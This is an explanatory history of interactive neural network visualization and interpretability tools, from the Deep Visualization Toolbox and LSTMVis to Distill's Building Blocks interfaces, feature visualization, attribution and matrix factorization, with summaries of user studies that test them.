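# A history of interactive neural network visualization tools before automated neuron description

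## What these tools show and where they came from

Interactive neural network visualization tools are web pages, notebooks and desktop programs that display the inner workings of a trained neural network so that a person can examine its parts by hand. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training on examples sets its constants, called weights, but nothing in the finished network labels what each one is for. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere built a series of these tools, first for image classifiers and then for language models. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, a large language model, to write short descriptions of the neurons in the older model GPT-2, and software began to take over some of the interpretation people had done by eye.

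### Inside an image classifier

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) used a network nearly identical to AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights, which is small by present standards. The network takes a photograph of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. It outputs 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

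The network's layers lie between its input and output. Each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before. A neuron is one of these computed numbers, and its activation is its value for a particular photograph. To calculate it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative.

The 1,000 scores at the end are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

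p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the logit for "Egyptian cat" is 2 higher than the logit for "computer keyboard", the network assigns the cat about 7.4 times the probability of the keyboard, whatever the other 998 scores are. Many tools report effects on logits rather than probabilities. A logit is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so one can split it into contributions from those activations, whereas each probability also depends on the logits of every other class.

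The early layers of this network are convolutional, which means that each small detector, called a channel, runs with the same weights at every position of the image. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each applied at 13 by 13 positions, so it produces 43,264 activations for a single photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an article in the online journal Distill, describes such a layer as a cube of numbers, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell of the cube is one neuron. A slice for one channel is a 13 by 13 map of where that detector fired, and a slice for one position is a list of 256 numbers, one from each detector.

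Most writing on image networks loosely uses "neuron" for what is called a channel above. For example, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), also in Distill, describes each neuron as evaluated hundreds of times per image, once for every overlapping patch.

The cube holds only numbers, however it is sliced. Announcing the Building Blocks article on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that asking which neurons are active produces answers like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which do not help even experts much.

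### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this history are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and models of the GPT family predict the next token from those before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that suits the tools well. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary.

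Two kinds of component add to the stream. The first, attention heads, move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights, which sum to one, to the tokens it can draw on. It then takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a head might put 0.8 of its weight on "cat" when processing "it", so most of what the head adds there would come from "cat". In GPT models, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. Heads in BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, can also draw on later tokens.

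The grid of weights, one row per token, is the attention pattern. A diagram of it shows only where a head takes information from. Elhage and colleagues stress that this is completely separable from what the head takes and what it writes at the destination.

The other component is the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. A neuron in a transformer is one hidden unit of this block. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) uses the same definition. In older models, a neuron has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. Its activation depends on how well the stream matches the input weights, and the neuron adds its output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. A tool can therefore examine a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it or by working out which next tokens its output vector favours. Newer models often use gated neurons,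 which have two sets of input weights and whose activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. Gerstner and Schütze built their own viewer because earlier ones assume ungated neurons, often implicitly.

One reason to display neurons rather than the residual stream is that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices that touch it to match, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Neurons and attention heads are definite parts of the model, but there are a great many of them. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had had much less success with MLP layers than with attention.

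### Why one neuron can respond to several things

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in *Zoom In*. It is a unit in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a property that cats and cars share and found none. Images generated to excite the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

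Their explanation comes from following a car detector through the network. In one middle layer, a single channel detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The next layer has no comparable channel, and the car signal goes instead to several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, because later layers can still tell which of the two was present as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition is possible because a layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

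The tracing of the car signal is solid because readers can check it in the weights. The explanation of why training produces this arrangement is more of a conjecture, and the essay presents its larger claims about networks as speculative. Whatever the cause, neurons with several meanings make a network hard to inspect by hand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. Language models have this problem too. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

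A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a much larger set of units. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations with only a few units active on any input. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers hope it will have a single meaning, unlike the neurons, which have several. Gerstner and Schütze trace this line of work back to Sharkey and colleagues in 2022, and cite recent studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always beat simpler methods.

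### Three tools from before 2018

In *ActiVis*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) list several earlier tools for visualizing neural networks, including a system by Tzeng and Ma that drew each neuron as a node, Andrej Karpathy's in-browser networks, and the teaching page TensorFlow Playground. They judged that none of these could handle large datasets or the complex models that companies used.

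The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015, ran the classifier described above on live webcam video. It displayed the fifth convolutional layer as 256 grey images, one per channel, each 13 squares by 13. The images changed as the user moved or held things up to the camera. Selecting a channel showed an enlarged map of its activations, the nine patches of training photographs that had activated it most, a set of images generated to activate it, and a rendering of which pixels were responsible.

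Channel 151 detected faces, although ImageNet has no category for them. Its nine top patches were all human, but it also fired for a cat in front of the camera and for lions in a photograph. Channel 2's top nine images showed dog faces and no flowers, so an analyst who saw only those would have called it a dog detector. The generated images suggested that it also responded to flowers, but this became clear only through an unplanned input, when it fired for flowers printed on a blanket in a live picture. Channel 2 was thus an example of a neuron with two apparent meanings, five years before *Zoom In*.

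The live view also showed that, with no ImageNet object in front of the camera, camera noise alone made the output probabilities jump around, while detectors in the fifth layer held steady. Yosinski and colleagues present these observations as intuition gained from using the tool, and they did not measure how often a channel has a clear meaning. The design also depended on a small network, in which data followed a single path from input to output and even the largest layer, when tiled, took up a square only 550 pixels a side.

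Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) at Harvard carried the idea over to text with *LSTMVis*. They built it for recurrent networks, the main language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a vector of neuron values, which the tool plots as lines running along the sentence. The user highlights a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool then finds the neurons that stay above the threshold for the whole phrase and, if the user chooses, drop below it just before or after. It searches the dataset for other stretches of text where the same neurons are on and lists the top 50, ranked by the number of neurons in common.

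In a model trained only to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned other noun phrases, nearly all starting with different words. Because a list of matches can suggest a pattern but cannot establish it, Strobelt and colleagues computed the on-off pattern for every labelled noun phrase and verb phrase outside the tool, and found that the patterns separated the two groups. Single neurons in text models rarely had a meaning one could name, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas. But in a model trained on pop-song chords, single neurons did follow whole progressions.

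LSTMVis loaded activations from files instead of running the network itself, so it worked with any software that could export them. The web address contained everything needed to replay a view, so users could send each other findings. The demo drew about 5,600 visitors in its first week. Over a longer period, only about a tenth of visitors tried the tool, and most of those used only the datasets in the introductory video.

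ActiVis, from Facebook and Georgia Tech, was designed to work at large scale. Its main display is a grid with a column for each neuron and a row for each test example or the average over a group of examples. Darker dots show stronger activation. Users define the groups, such as all questions that contain "where". Kahng and colleagues compute all the group averages with one matrix product, SᵀA, followed by normalization, where S records which examples belong to which groups and A holds the activations. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of examples. To save storage, the system computes activations in advance only for layers that users have requested.

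Kahng and colleagues describe a scenario in which a network that sorts questions into six types misclassifies "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as asking for a description rather than a number. The imagined user groups all questions that begin with "What is", finds no clear pattern in the group's row, and concludes that the network has not learned to tell such questions apart. The evidence from real users is thin, coming from one-hour sessions with three Facebook employees. One employee noticed neurons that never activated and decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether that helped.

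The two teams disagreed about overview maps. Kahng and colleagues added a two-dimensional map of all the examples, made with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar activation vectors near each other. Strobelt and colleagues had tried similar projections and found that they revealed little on large datasets. This may be because the teams studied different kinds of networks, since a classifier's last layers are trained to separate a handful of classes and a language model's are not.

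### The gap that the Distill authors saw

ActiVis and LSTMVis have carefully designed interfaces, but both still show a neuron as an anonymous column or line. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues criticized this in 2018. They argued that machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods for interpreting networks, such as generating an image of what a neuron detects or estimating how much each part contributed to an output, but had studied these methods one at a time and neglected the interfaces. Researchers in human-computer interaction had built rich interfaces without engaging deeply with the methods. The result for users, they wrote, was "impoverished interfaces", such as a heatmap over the pixels for one class at a time.

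The charge is a little broad. The Deep Visualization Toolbox had shown live activations, generated images and real photographs side by side three years earlier, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does allow for a few exceptions. It cites all three older tools and thanks Yosinski for feedback, but traces its own designs to interface demonstrations that Alexander Mordvintsev, one of its authors, made in 2015.

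### The main tools, 2018 to 2023

The older tools differed in when they did the computing. The Toolbox ran the network while the user watched, so users could try any input. LSTMVis and ActiVis displayed stored results, which open quickly and scale well but cover only inputs chosen beforehand. The later tools differ in the same way. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope gave the number of vision models as eight in one sentence and nine in another.

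| Date | Tool | Maker | Model inspected | Unit shown | Precomputed or live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2018 | Building Blocks interfaces | Google Brain | GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | Neurons, positions, channels and groups of them | Precomputed, with notebooks for rerunning |
| March 2019 | Activation atlases | Google and OpenAI | InceptionV1 | Averages of similar activation vectors | Precomputed |
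| 2019 | BertViz | Jesse Vig | BERT, GPT-2 and other transformers | Attention heads | Live |
| April 2020 | OpenAI Microscope | OpenAI | Eight or nine vision models | Channels | Precomputed |
| 2020 | Language Interpretability Tool | Google | Language models that the user connects | Test examples, predictions and saliency maps | Live |
| 2020–21 | Ecco | Jay Alammar | GPT-2 and other transformers | Tokens, layers and groups of MLP neurons | Live |
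| 2022 | Neuroscope | Neel Nanda | A range of language models | MLP neurons | Precomputed |
| 2022 | LM-Debugger | Mor Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 | MLP neurons, with adjustable activations | Live |
| May 2023 | Neuron viewer | OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | About 307,000 MLP neurons | Precomputed |

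## Generated images as labels for neurons

The Distill article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* aimed to replace the anonymous columns and lines of earlier interfaces with pictures. The pictures come from feature visualization, which searches for an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron or channel. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009. Later researchers treat the recipe in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) as standard. Distill published that article four months before *Building Blocks*.

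### From noise to a picture

Training changes a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualization does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. A program starts with random noise, runs the network on it and reads off the activation of the chosen neuron. It then works backwards through the network to calculate, for every colour value of every pixel, how much a small increase would raise that activation. It moves each value slightly in the direction that helps and repeats the process with the new image. This is gradient ascent:

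x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the activation and η sets the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps per image. For most of their pictures, they maximized a whole channel at all positions rather than a single neuron. For pictures of an output class, raising the logit worked better than raising the probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes unlikely.

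Without further constraints the procedure ends in fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Part of the cause seems to be layers that skip or pool positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though the 2017 article does not claim a full explanation. Every usable version therefore adds constraints. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the search with a penalty R for unrealistic images, and also with an average over small random transformations τ. Together these give

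x* = arg max_x E_τ[a(τ(x))] − λR(x)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers have used four main kinds of constraint:

- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, or a slight blur at each step, prevents speckle. It also wears away real detail such as edges.
- Random transformations prevent patterns that excite the neuron only at one exact alignment. The 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again.
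- The program can adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, scaled so that coarse patterns change faster than fine ones. This slows the build-up of noise without forbidding fine detail. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it changes the final picture or only gets there sooner.
- A second network that generates realistic images can restrict the search to things that look like photographs. The results are the most lifelike, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

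Even a clean picture can mislead if there is only one. The picture for unit 143 in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures together and added a term that rewards them for differing:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

G_a records how strongly each pair of channels fires together in picture a, and cos is the cosine similarity between two such records. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Because the term pushes the pictures to differ, it can also bring unrelated objects into them.

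### The semantic dictionary

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* takes the activations at one position in a photograph, replaces each channel's number with that channel's generated image, and sorts the images by activation, strongest first. It calls the result a semantic dictionary.

The running example is a photograph of a labrador retriever. The dictionary shows the list for a position on the dog as a row of pictures, many of them recognizable as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. Repeating this across the photograph shows what the network detects in each place, and repeating it across layers shows a progression from edges to shapes to parts of objects. The pictures reveal that GoogLeNet has floppy-ear detectors, although "floppy ear" is not one of its 1,000 classes, and that they are active on this dog. A separate calculation, called attribution, is needed to tell whether they contributed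 to the answer "labrador retriever".

A dictionary of neurons could use photographs as its entries, and audio clips would be the natural entries for a network that processes sound. The paper uses generated images to avoid spurious correlations. It states that the interface assumes a neuron means roughly the same thing in different photographs and that the neuron's picture shows that meaning. The first assumption fails for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

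### The case against words

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that replacing a channel's generated image with a written label such as "floppy ear" loses information, and gives three cases. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears and in what surrounds them, and a single label would hide those differences. Other patterns, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, are familiar but have no good name. A network may also learn abstractions so alien to people that language could not describe them at all.

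Later tools, such as OpenAI's 2023 viewer, gave neurons written descriptions instead, and researchers still ask language models for such descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a prompt that asks Gemini 2.0 Flash for a short description of one component of a neuron. The description must be specific but also capture the general concept, and these two requirements are in tension in the way the floppy-ear case suggests.

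The first two cases are objections to short labels more than to words. The article conveys the differences between the ear detectors in a few words and describes the light on the water well enough for a reader to picture it. The alien abstractions would be a more serious problem, but the article gives no example of one. The nearest candidates in later work are the high-low frequency detectors described in *Zoom In*. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Olah and colleagues had not expected them and found them confusing at first, but their explanation fits in a sentence. Someone still had to work out that explanation, so pictures may be most useful before anyone has a good description.

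Pictures lose information too. The single image for unit 143 would have led a reader to the wrong word. To test the argument directly, researchers could show some people a channel's generated image and others a written description, then compare how well each group predicts the channel's activations. The experiments below instead compare generated images with photographs.

### Testing the images on people

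*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on a network's intermediate layers. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it least. These reference images were either generated with the 2017 recipe or taken from ImageNet. Participants chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more.

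The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with generated images, against 50% for guessing. With photographs they reached 92 ± 2%, and they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the scores were 72 ± 4% with generated images and 91 ± 3% with photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, which is closest to how a semantic dictionary presents a channel, the scores fell to about 65% and 73% respectively. People who knew such networks well did no better than lay people. Channels that the researchers had picked for clarity gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

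These results show that generated images help, but less than photographs. The task may favour photographs, because the test images were photographs that strongly excite the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is a good answer for someone checking a classifier, but the experiment tested only one use of generated images and one way of making them.

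In their channel-by-channel analysis, some of the hardest channels seemed to detect features that match no human concept, so showing images instead of words had not solved the problem of alien abstractions. But the researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, and could not themselves explain how. Images may therefore convey something that even experts struggle to put into words.

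The main argument for generated images is that they separate what causes a neuron to fire from what only correlates with its firing. Olah and colleagues point out that everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Photographs of dogs' eyes, by contrast, usually contain dogs' faces too, so they may not show which of the two matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this argument with 323 crowd workers. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more.

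| Reference images shown | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Generated images | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of generated images and photographs | 66–67% |

Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Defenders of the method recommend viewing generated images together with dataset examples, but five photographs and four generated images worked no better than nine of either kind. However, the task was hard whatever the participants saw. For most channels they did little better than chance, and a patch of fixed size cannot cover a feature exactly. The study found that generated images gave no special causal insight and that photographs had no advantage over them.

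*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), by the same group, repeated the 2020 task on a much larger scale, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than generated images for every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. However, researchers had tuned the settings for generating images mainly on GoogLeNet, and the team had to adapt them automatically for the other networks, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. Generated images were clearly more useful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a classifier) than for its ordinary counterpart. Even photographs gave scores of only about 80%, which dropped sharply when the test photographs were less extreme.

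### Pictures that can be faked

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could change a unit's generated image without changing how the unit responds to photographs. They replaced InceptionV1's output unit for feathers with one that acts like the feather unit on photographs and like the doughnut unit on generated images. A small added classifier, which told the two kinds of input apart with 99.49% accuracy, determined which behavior the replacement used. Feature visualization of the replacement therefore produces a doughnut. When they replaced every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

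A second method needed no classifier. Generated images usually drive activations far higher than photographs do, so an added component can stay inactive on photographs but determine the result during visualization. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to produce nearly identical pictures for all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, without changing its accuracy.

Both tricks require someone to alter the network, which the researchers concede may rarely be plausible. The tricks matter to a regulator examining a company's model, but much less to a team studying its own. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. For each layer, they measured how closely the activations for a class's generated image matched those for real photographs of that class. A score of 1 means they were as similar as the activations for two photographs of the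 same class, and 0 means they were only as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a generated image need not share a photograph's low-level features, such as colours and textures, but the mismatch they found extends to layers that respond to parts of objects. They tested only images generated for output classes, so the finding does not directly apply to the hidden channels of a semantic dictionary.

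Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Feature visualization looks for the inputs where a function is highest or lowest, and these extremes reveal little about its values elsewhere. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes that behaves so differently in between that no method can reliably predict both from the extremes alone. The images therefore can't guarantee a correct prediction, but the proof doesn't show that they mislead in typical cases. Predictions from nine photographs would also fail for an arbitrary function. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods.

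Olah and colleagues had worked this way before these experiments appeared. In *Zoom In*, the generated image is one of seven kinds of evidence that certain channels detect curves. The team also looked at photographs, tried artificial curves at many angles, and rotated images until the detector for the next angle responded instead. They read the curve-detecting pattern in the weights, checked which later channels use the output, and rebuilt the detector by setting its weights by hand. A hidden switch like the one Geirhos and colleagues built would probably show up in the weights.

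### Repairs for newer image networks

Researchers still use feature visualization in vision, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes its method as plain gradient ascent. But on newer networks the 2017 recipe fails, no matter how many random transformations are added. Fel and colleagues found that its images for a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, contained far more fine detail than real photographs. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. It keeps the strength of each wave at the average for real photographs and adjusts only where the peaks fall. MACO needs two kinds of random transformation, compared with about a dozen in the older recipe.

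*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing the activation. It records how strongly earlier layers respond to real images from a class, or to the patches that most activate a channel, then adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repeated patterns that would produce unusually many high activations. For hidden channels, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so that a picture of a beak does not include grass just because grass often appears behind birds.

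To test whether the pictures were recognizable, Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to classify them. For ResNet-50, CLIP chose the correct class for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 7% of those from the 2017 recipe, compared with 69% of real photographs. For one large vision transformer, it was correct for 68% of VITAL's images, 4% of MACO's and 2% of those from the 2017 recipe, compared with 65% of real photographs. In a separate study, 58 people also described the images in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's images came closest to the correct class.

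The improvement comes partly from making the pictures depend on photographs. *Feature Visualization* had warned that stronger constraints of this kind bring back the misleading correlations that generated images should avoid, and VITAL uses relevance weighting to try to limit them. The 58-person study compared VITAL with other generated images but did not test whether people learn more from VITAL's picture of a channel than from the photographs used to make it, so the challenge that Borowski and colleagues raised in 2020 remains unanswered.

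### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts, whereas tokens are discrete. A program can instead adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, which vary continuously, and then replace each vector with that of the nearest real token, but this replacement can lose much of the activation. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an unsuccessful 2018 attempt to adapt the technique to BERT with a smooth approximation of token choice. *ContextBench* (2025) reports that such early methods partly succeeded on smaller models.

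More recent methods search among real tokens. They use the gradient to estimate which replacements might raise the activation, try some of them and keep the best. Without constraints, this search usually produces gibberish, the textual counterpart of noise in an image. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and keep a range of results, from fluent text to text that strongly activates the neuron.

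They applied their method to a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example". The search found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find. The search was also erratic, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different random starts. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below about 5.

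Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied this unreliability using sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of candidates, so the gradient was a poor guide, although its top choices included some of the largest gains. Runs from the same starting prompt typically reached final activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation found in a dataset. Their method begins with a broader search and keeps several groups of prompts separate. It beat the standard gradient method on 70% of 486 features, and three raters found its prompts easier to interpret. Adding a penalty for improbable text to the standard method did not make its prompts noticeably clearer.

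For language models, the equivalent of choosing between pictures and words is choosing between example texts and descriptions of them. Cardoso and colleagues wrote explanations for their raters because some patterns were hard to infer from the dataset examples. Generating examples is also slow. Each of their runs took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, and at that rate, covering the roughly 307,000 neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 viewer would take more than nine months. A dataset search, by contrast, can collect examples for thousands of neurons in a single pass.

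## Attribution and grouping in the Building Blocks interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses attribution to find out whether the floppy-ear detectors helped to produce the answer "labrador retriever". Attribution scores each part of the network by its estimated contribution, and the semantic dictionary's generated images label the scores. Researchers could already have computed attribution between hidden layers, but without these labels they would have struggled to interpret the results.

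### Activation times gradient

All the article's interfaces estimate attribution by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises:

attribution of neuron i to class c = a_i · ∂z_c/∂a_i

Here a_i is the activation and z_c is the logit of the class. The derivative is the gradient, which one backward pass computes for every neuron.

Suppose a layer has one channel for floppy ears and one for pointed ears, and consider two positions in the photograph, the dog's left ear and its half-raised right ear. Each unit of floppy-ear activation raises the labrador logit by 0.5, and each unit of pointed-ear activation lowers it by 0.5. The floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 on the left ear and 1 on the right. The pointed-ear channel has an activation of 1 on both. The attributions are then:

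| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Pointed-ear channel | Total for position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left ear | 4 × 0.5 = +2.0 | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Right ear | 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Total for channel | +2.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |

Because the logit in this example is a weighted sum, the scores are exact. Setting the floppy-ear neuron to zero at the left ear would lower the logit by 2.0.

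The formula goes wrong when the output saturates, meaning that it stops responding to further evidence. Suppose that a later neuron, h, fires when the dog seems to have no floppy ears, and that it lowers the labrador logit z:

h = max(0, 1 − a₁ − a₂)

z = 3 − 3h

Here a₁ and a₂ are the floppy-ear activations on the left and right ears. If both are 1, then h is 0 and z is 3. A small change to either activation leaves h at 0, so both gradients are 0 and the formula gives each ear an attribution of 0. That is correct for either ear alone, since removing one leaves the logit at 3. But removing both lowers it to 0. How much each ear contributed depends on the order of removal, because removing the second ear causes the whole drop. The article calls this path-dependence.

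Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. If the activations for both ears rise together, the gradient is 3 for the first half and 0 for the rest, so each ear gets 1.5 and the total is right. The method needs several backward passes instead of one. According to the article, the attribution method can be replaced, and a better one should improve the interfaces built on it.

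The maps of positions in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" depart slightly from the plain formula. GoogLeNet's max-pooling layers pass on only the largest value in each small region, so the gradient flows back only to that input and forms checkerboard patterns like those in feature visualization. The article's code cancels these patterns by sharing the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations.

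### What each slice hides

A standard saliency map shows which pixels mattered for one class. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues that a single pixel means little by itself and changes with brightness or contrast, and that users cannot explore such a map further. Its interfaces instead apply attribution to a hidden layer's cube of activations, sliced by position or by channel.

The position view displays a grid over the photograph for each of several layers, with larger cells where the activations are stronger. The software computes each cell's attribution to all 1,000 classes, then compresses those 1,000 numbers into a colour. Hovering over a cell lists the classes it supports most. It also displays heatmaps over the other layers, which show how positions there relate to the selected one. This layer-to-layer attribution uses the same formula with a hidden neuron as the target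 instead of a class:

attribution of neuron s to a later neuron t = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s

A user can therefore trace a dog's ear back to the places where earlier layers detected its parts, or forward to what it supports. But a position's score is the sum of the contributions of all the channels there. In the table above, the right ear scores 0 and looks irrelevant because the contributions of two detectors there cancel out.

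The channel view shows the generated images of the channels that contributed most to the answer. Hovering over one displays a heatmap of where it fired in the photograph and lists the classes it supports. Clicking it brings up the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supported most. The article's opening figure uses this view to compare two possible classes for one photograph. It displays channels from a middle layer called mixed4d, filtered by their attribution to each class.

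A channel's score adds up its contributions at all positions, so readers cannot tell from the floppy-ear channel's +2.5 that most of it came from the left ear. The heatmap only partly restores this information, because it shows where the channel fired rather than where its firing affected the answer.

Showing neurons individually would avoid both kinds of loss, but a layer has tens of thousands of them. There are fewer channels, but the article estimates that a person would still need hours to check every one that slightly affects a single answer.

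### Groups made for one photograph

The article's solution is to combine neurons that act together. It flattens the cube into a matrix V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to V:

V ≈ W H

Each row of H describes a group as a mixture of channels, and the matching column of W shows how strongly that group is present at each position. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in W or H and usually minimizes the squared difference between V and WH.

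For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a tiny version of V might have three positions and three channels. Two groups describe it exactly:

| Position | Floppy ear | Brown texture | Grass | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle of the ear | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Edge of the ear | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Group 1 is (2, 1, 0), or two parts floppy ear to one part brown texture. Group 2 is (0, 1, 3), or one part brown texture to three parts grass. At the edge of the ear, one unit of each group adds up to (2, 2, 3). The brown-texture channel belongs to both groups, which neither a position view nor a channel view could show.

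In a real layer, the method replaces hundreds of channels with a few groups, and the interface can show each group as a picture and a map. The method doesn't allow negative numbers, which suits GoogLeNet because its activations are never negative. This constraint makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations, but in the authors' experience it also makes them more independent and easier to interpret. Ecco, a later notebook tool for language models, applied factorization to MLP neurons.

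Each set of groups applies only to the photograph it was computed from. Group 2 combines grass with brown texture because the lawn in this photograph is partly brown. In a photograph of a dog on a brown sofa, the texture channel would fire together with different channels, and many of the channels that detect the sofa would not appear in the old groups. The article therefore computes new groups for every image, so a user cannot look up what a group means in general or track the same group across many photographs.

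The designer also chooses what the factorization preserves. Fitting the activations summarizes what the network detected. Fitting the gradients would show what could change its answer, and fitting the attributions would show what produced the answer it gave. To link groups in different layers, the article splits each activation according to how much it contributes to each group in the later layer, then factorizes the result. Co-author Ian Johnson built a flow diagram of the linked groups, but the article says later work will probably replace this linking method.

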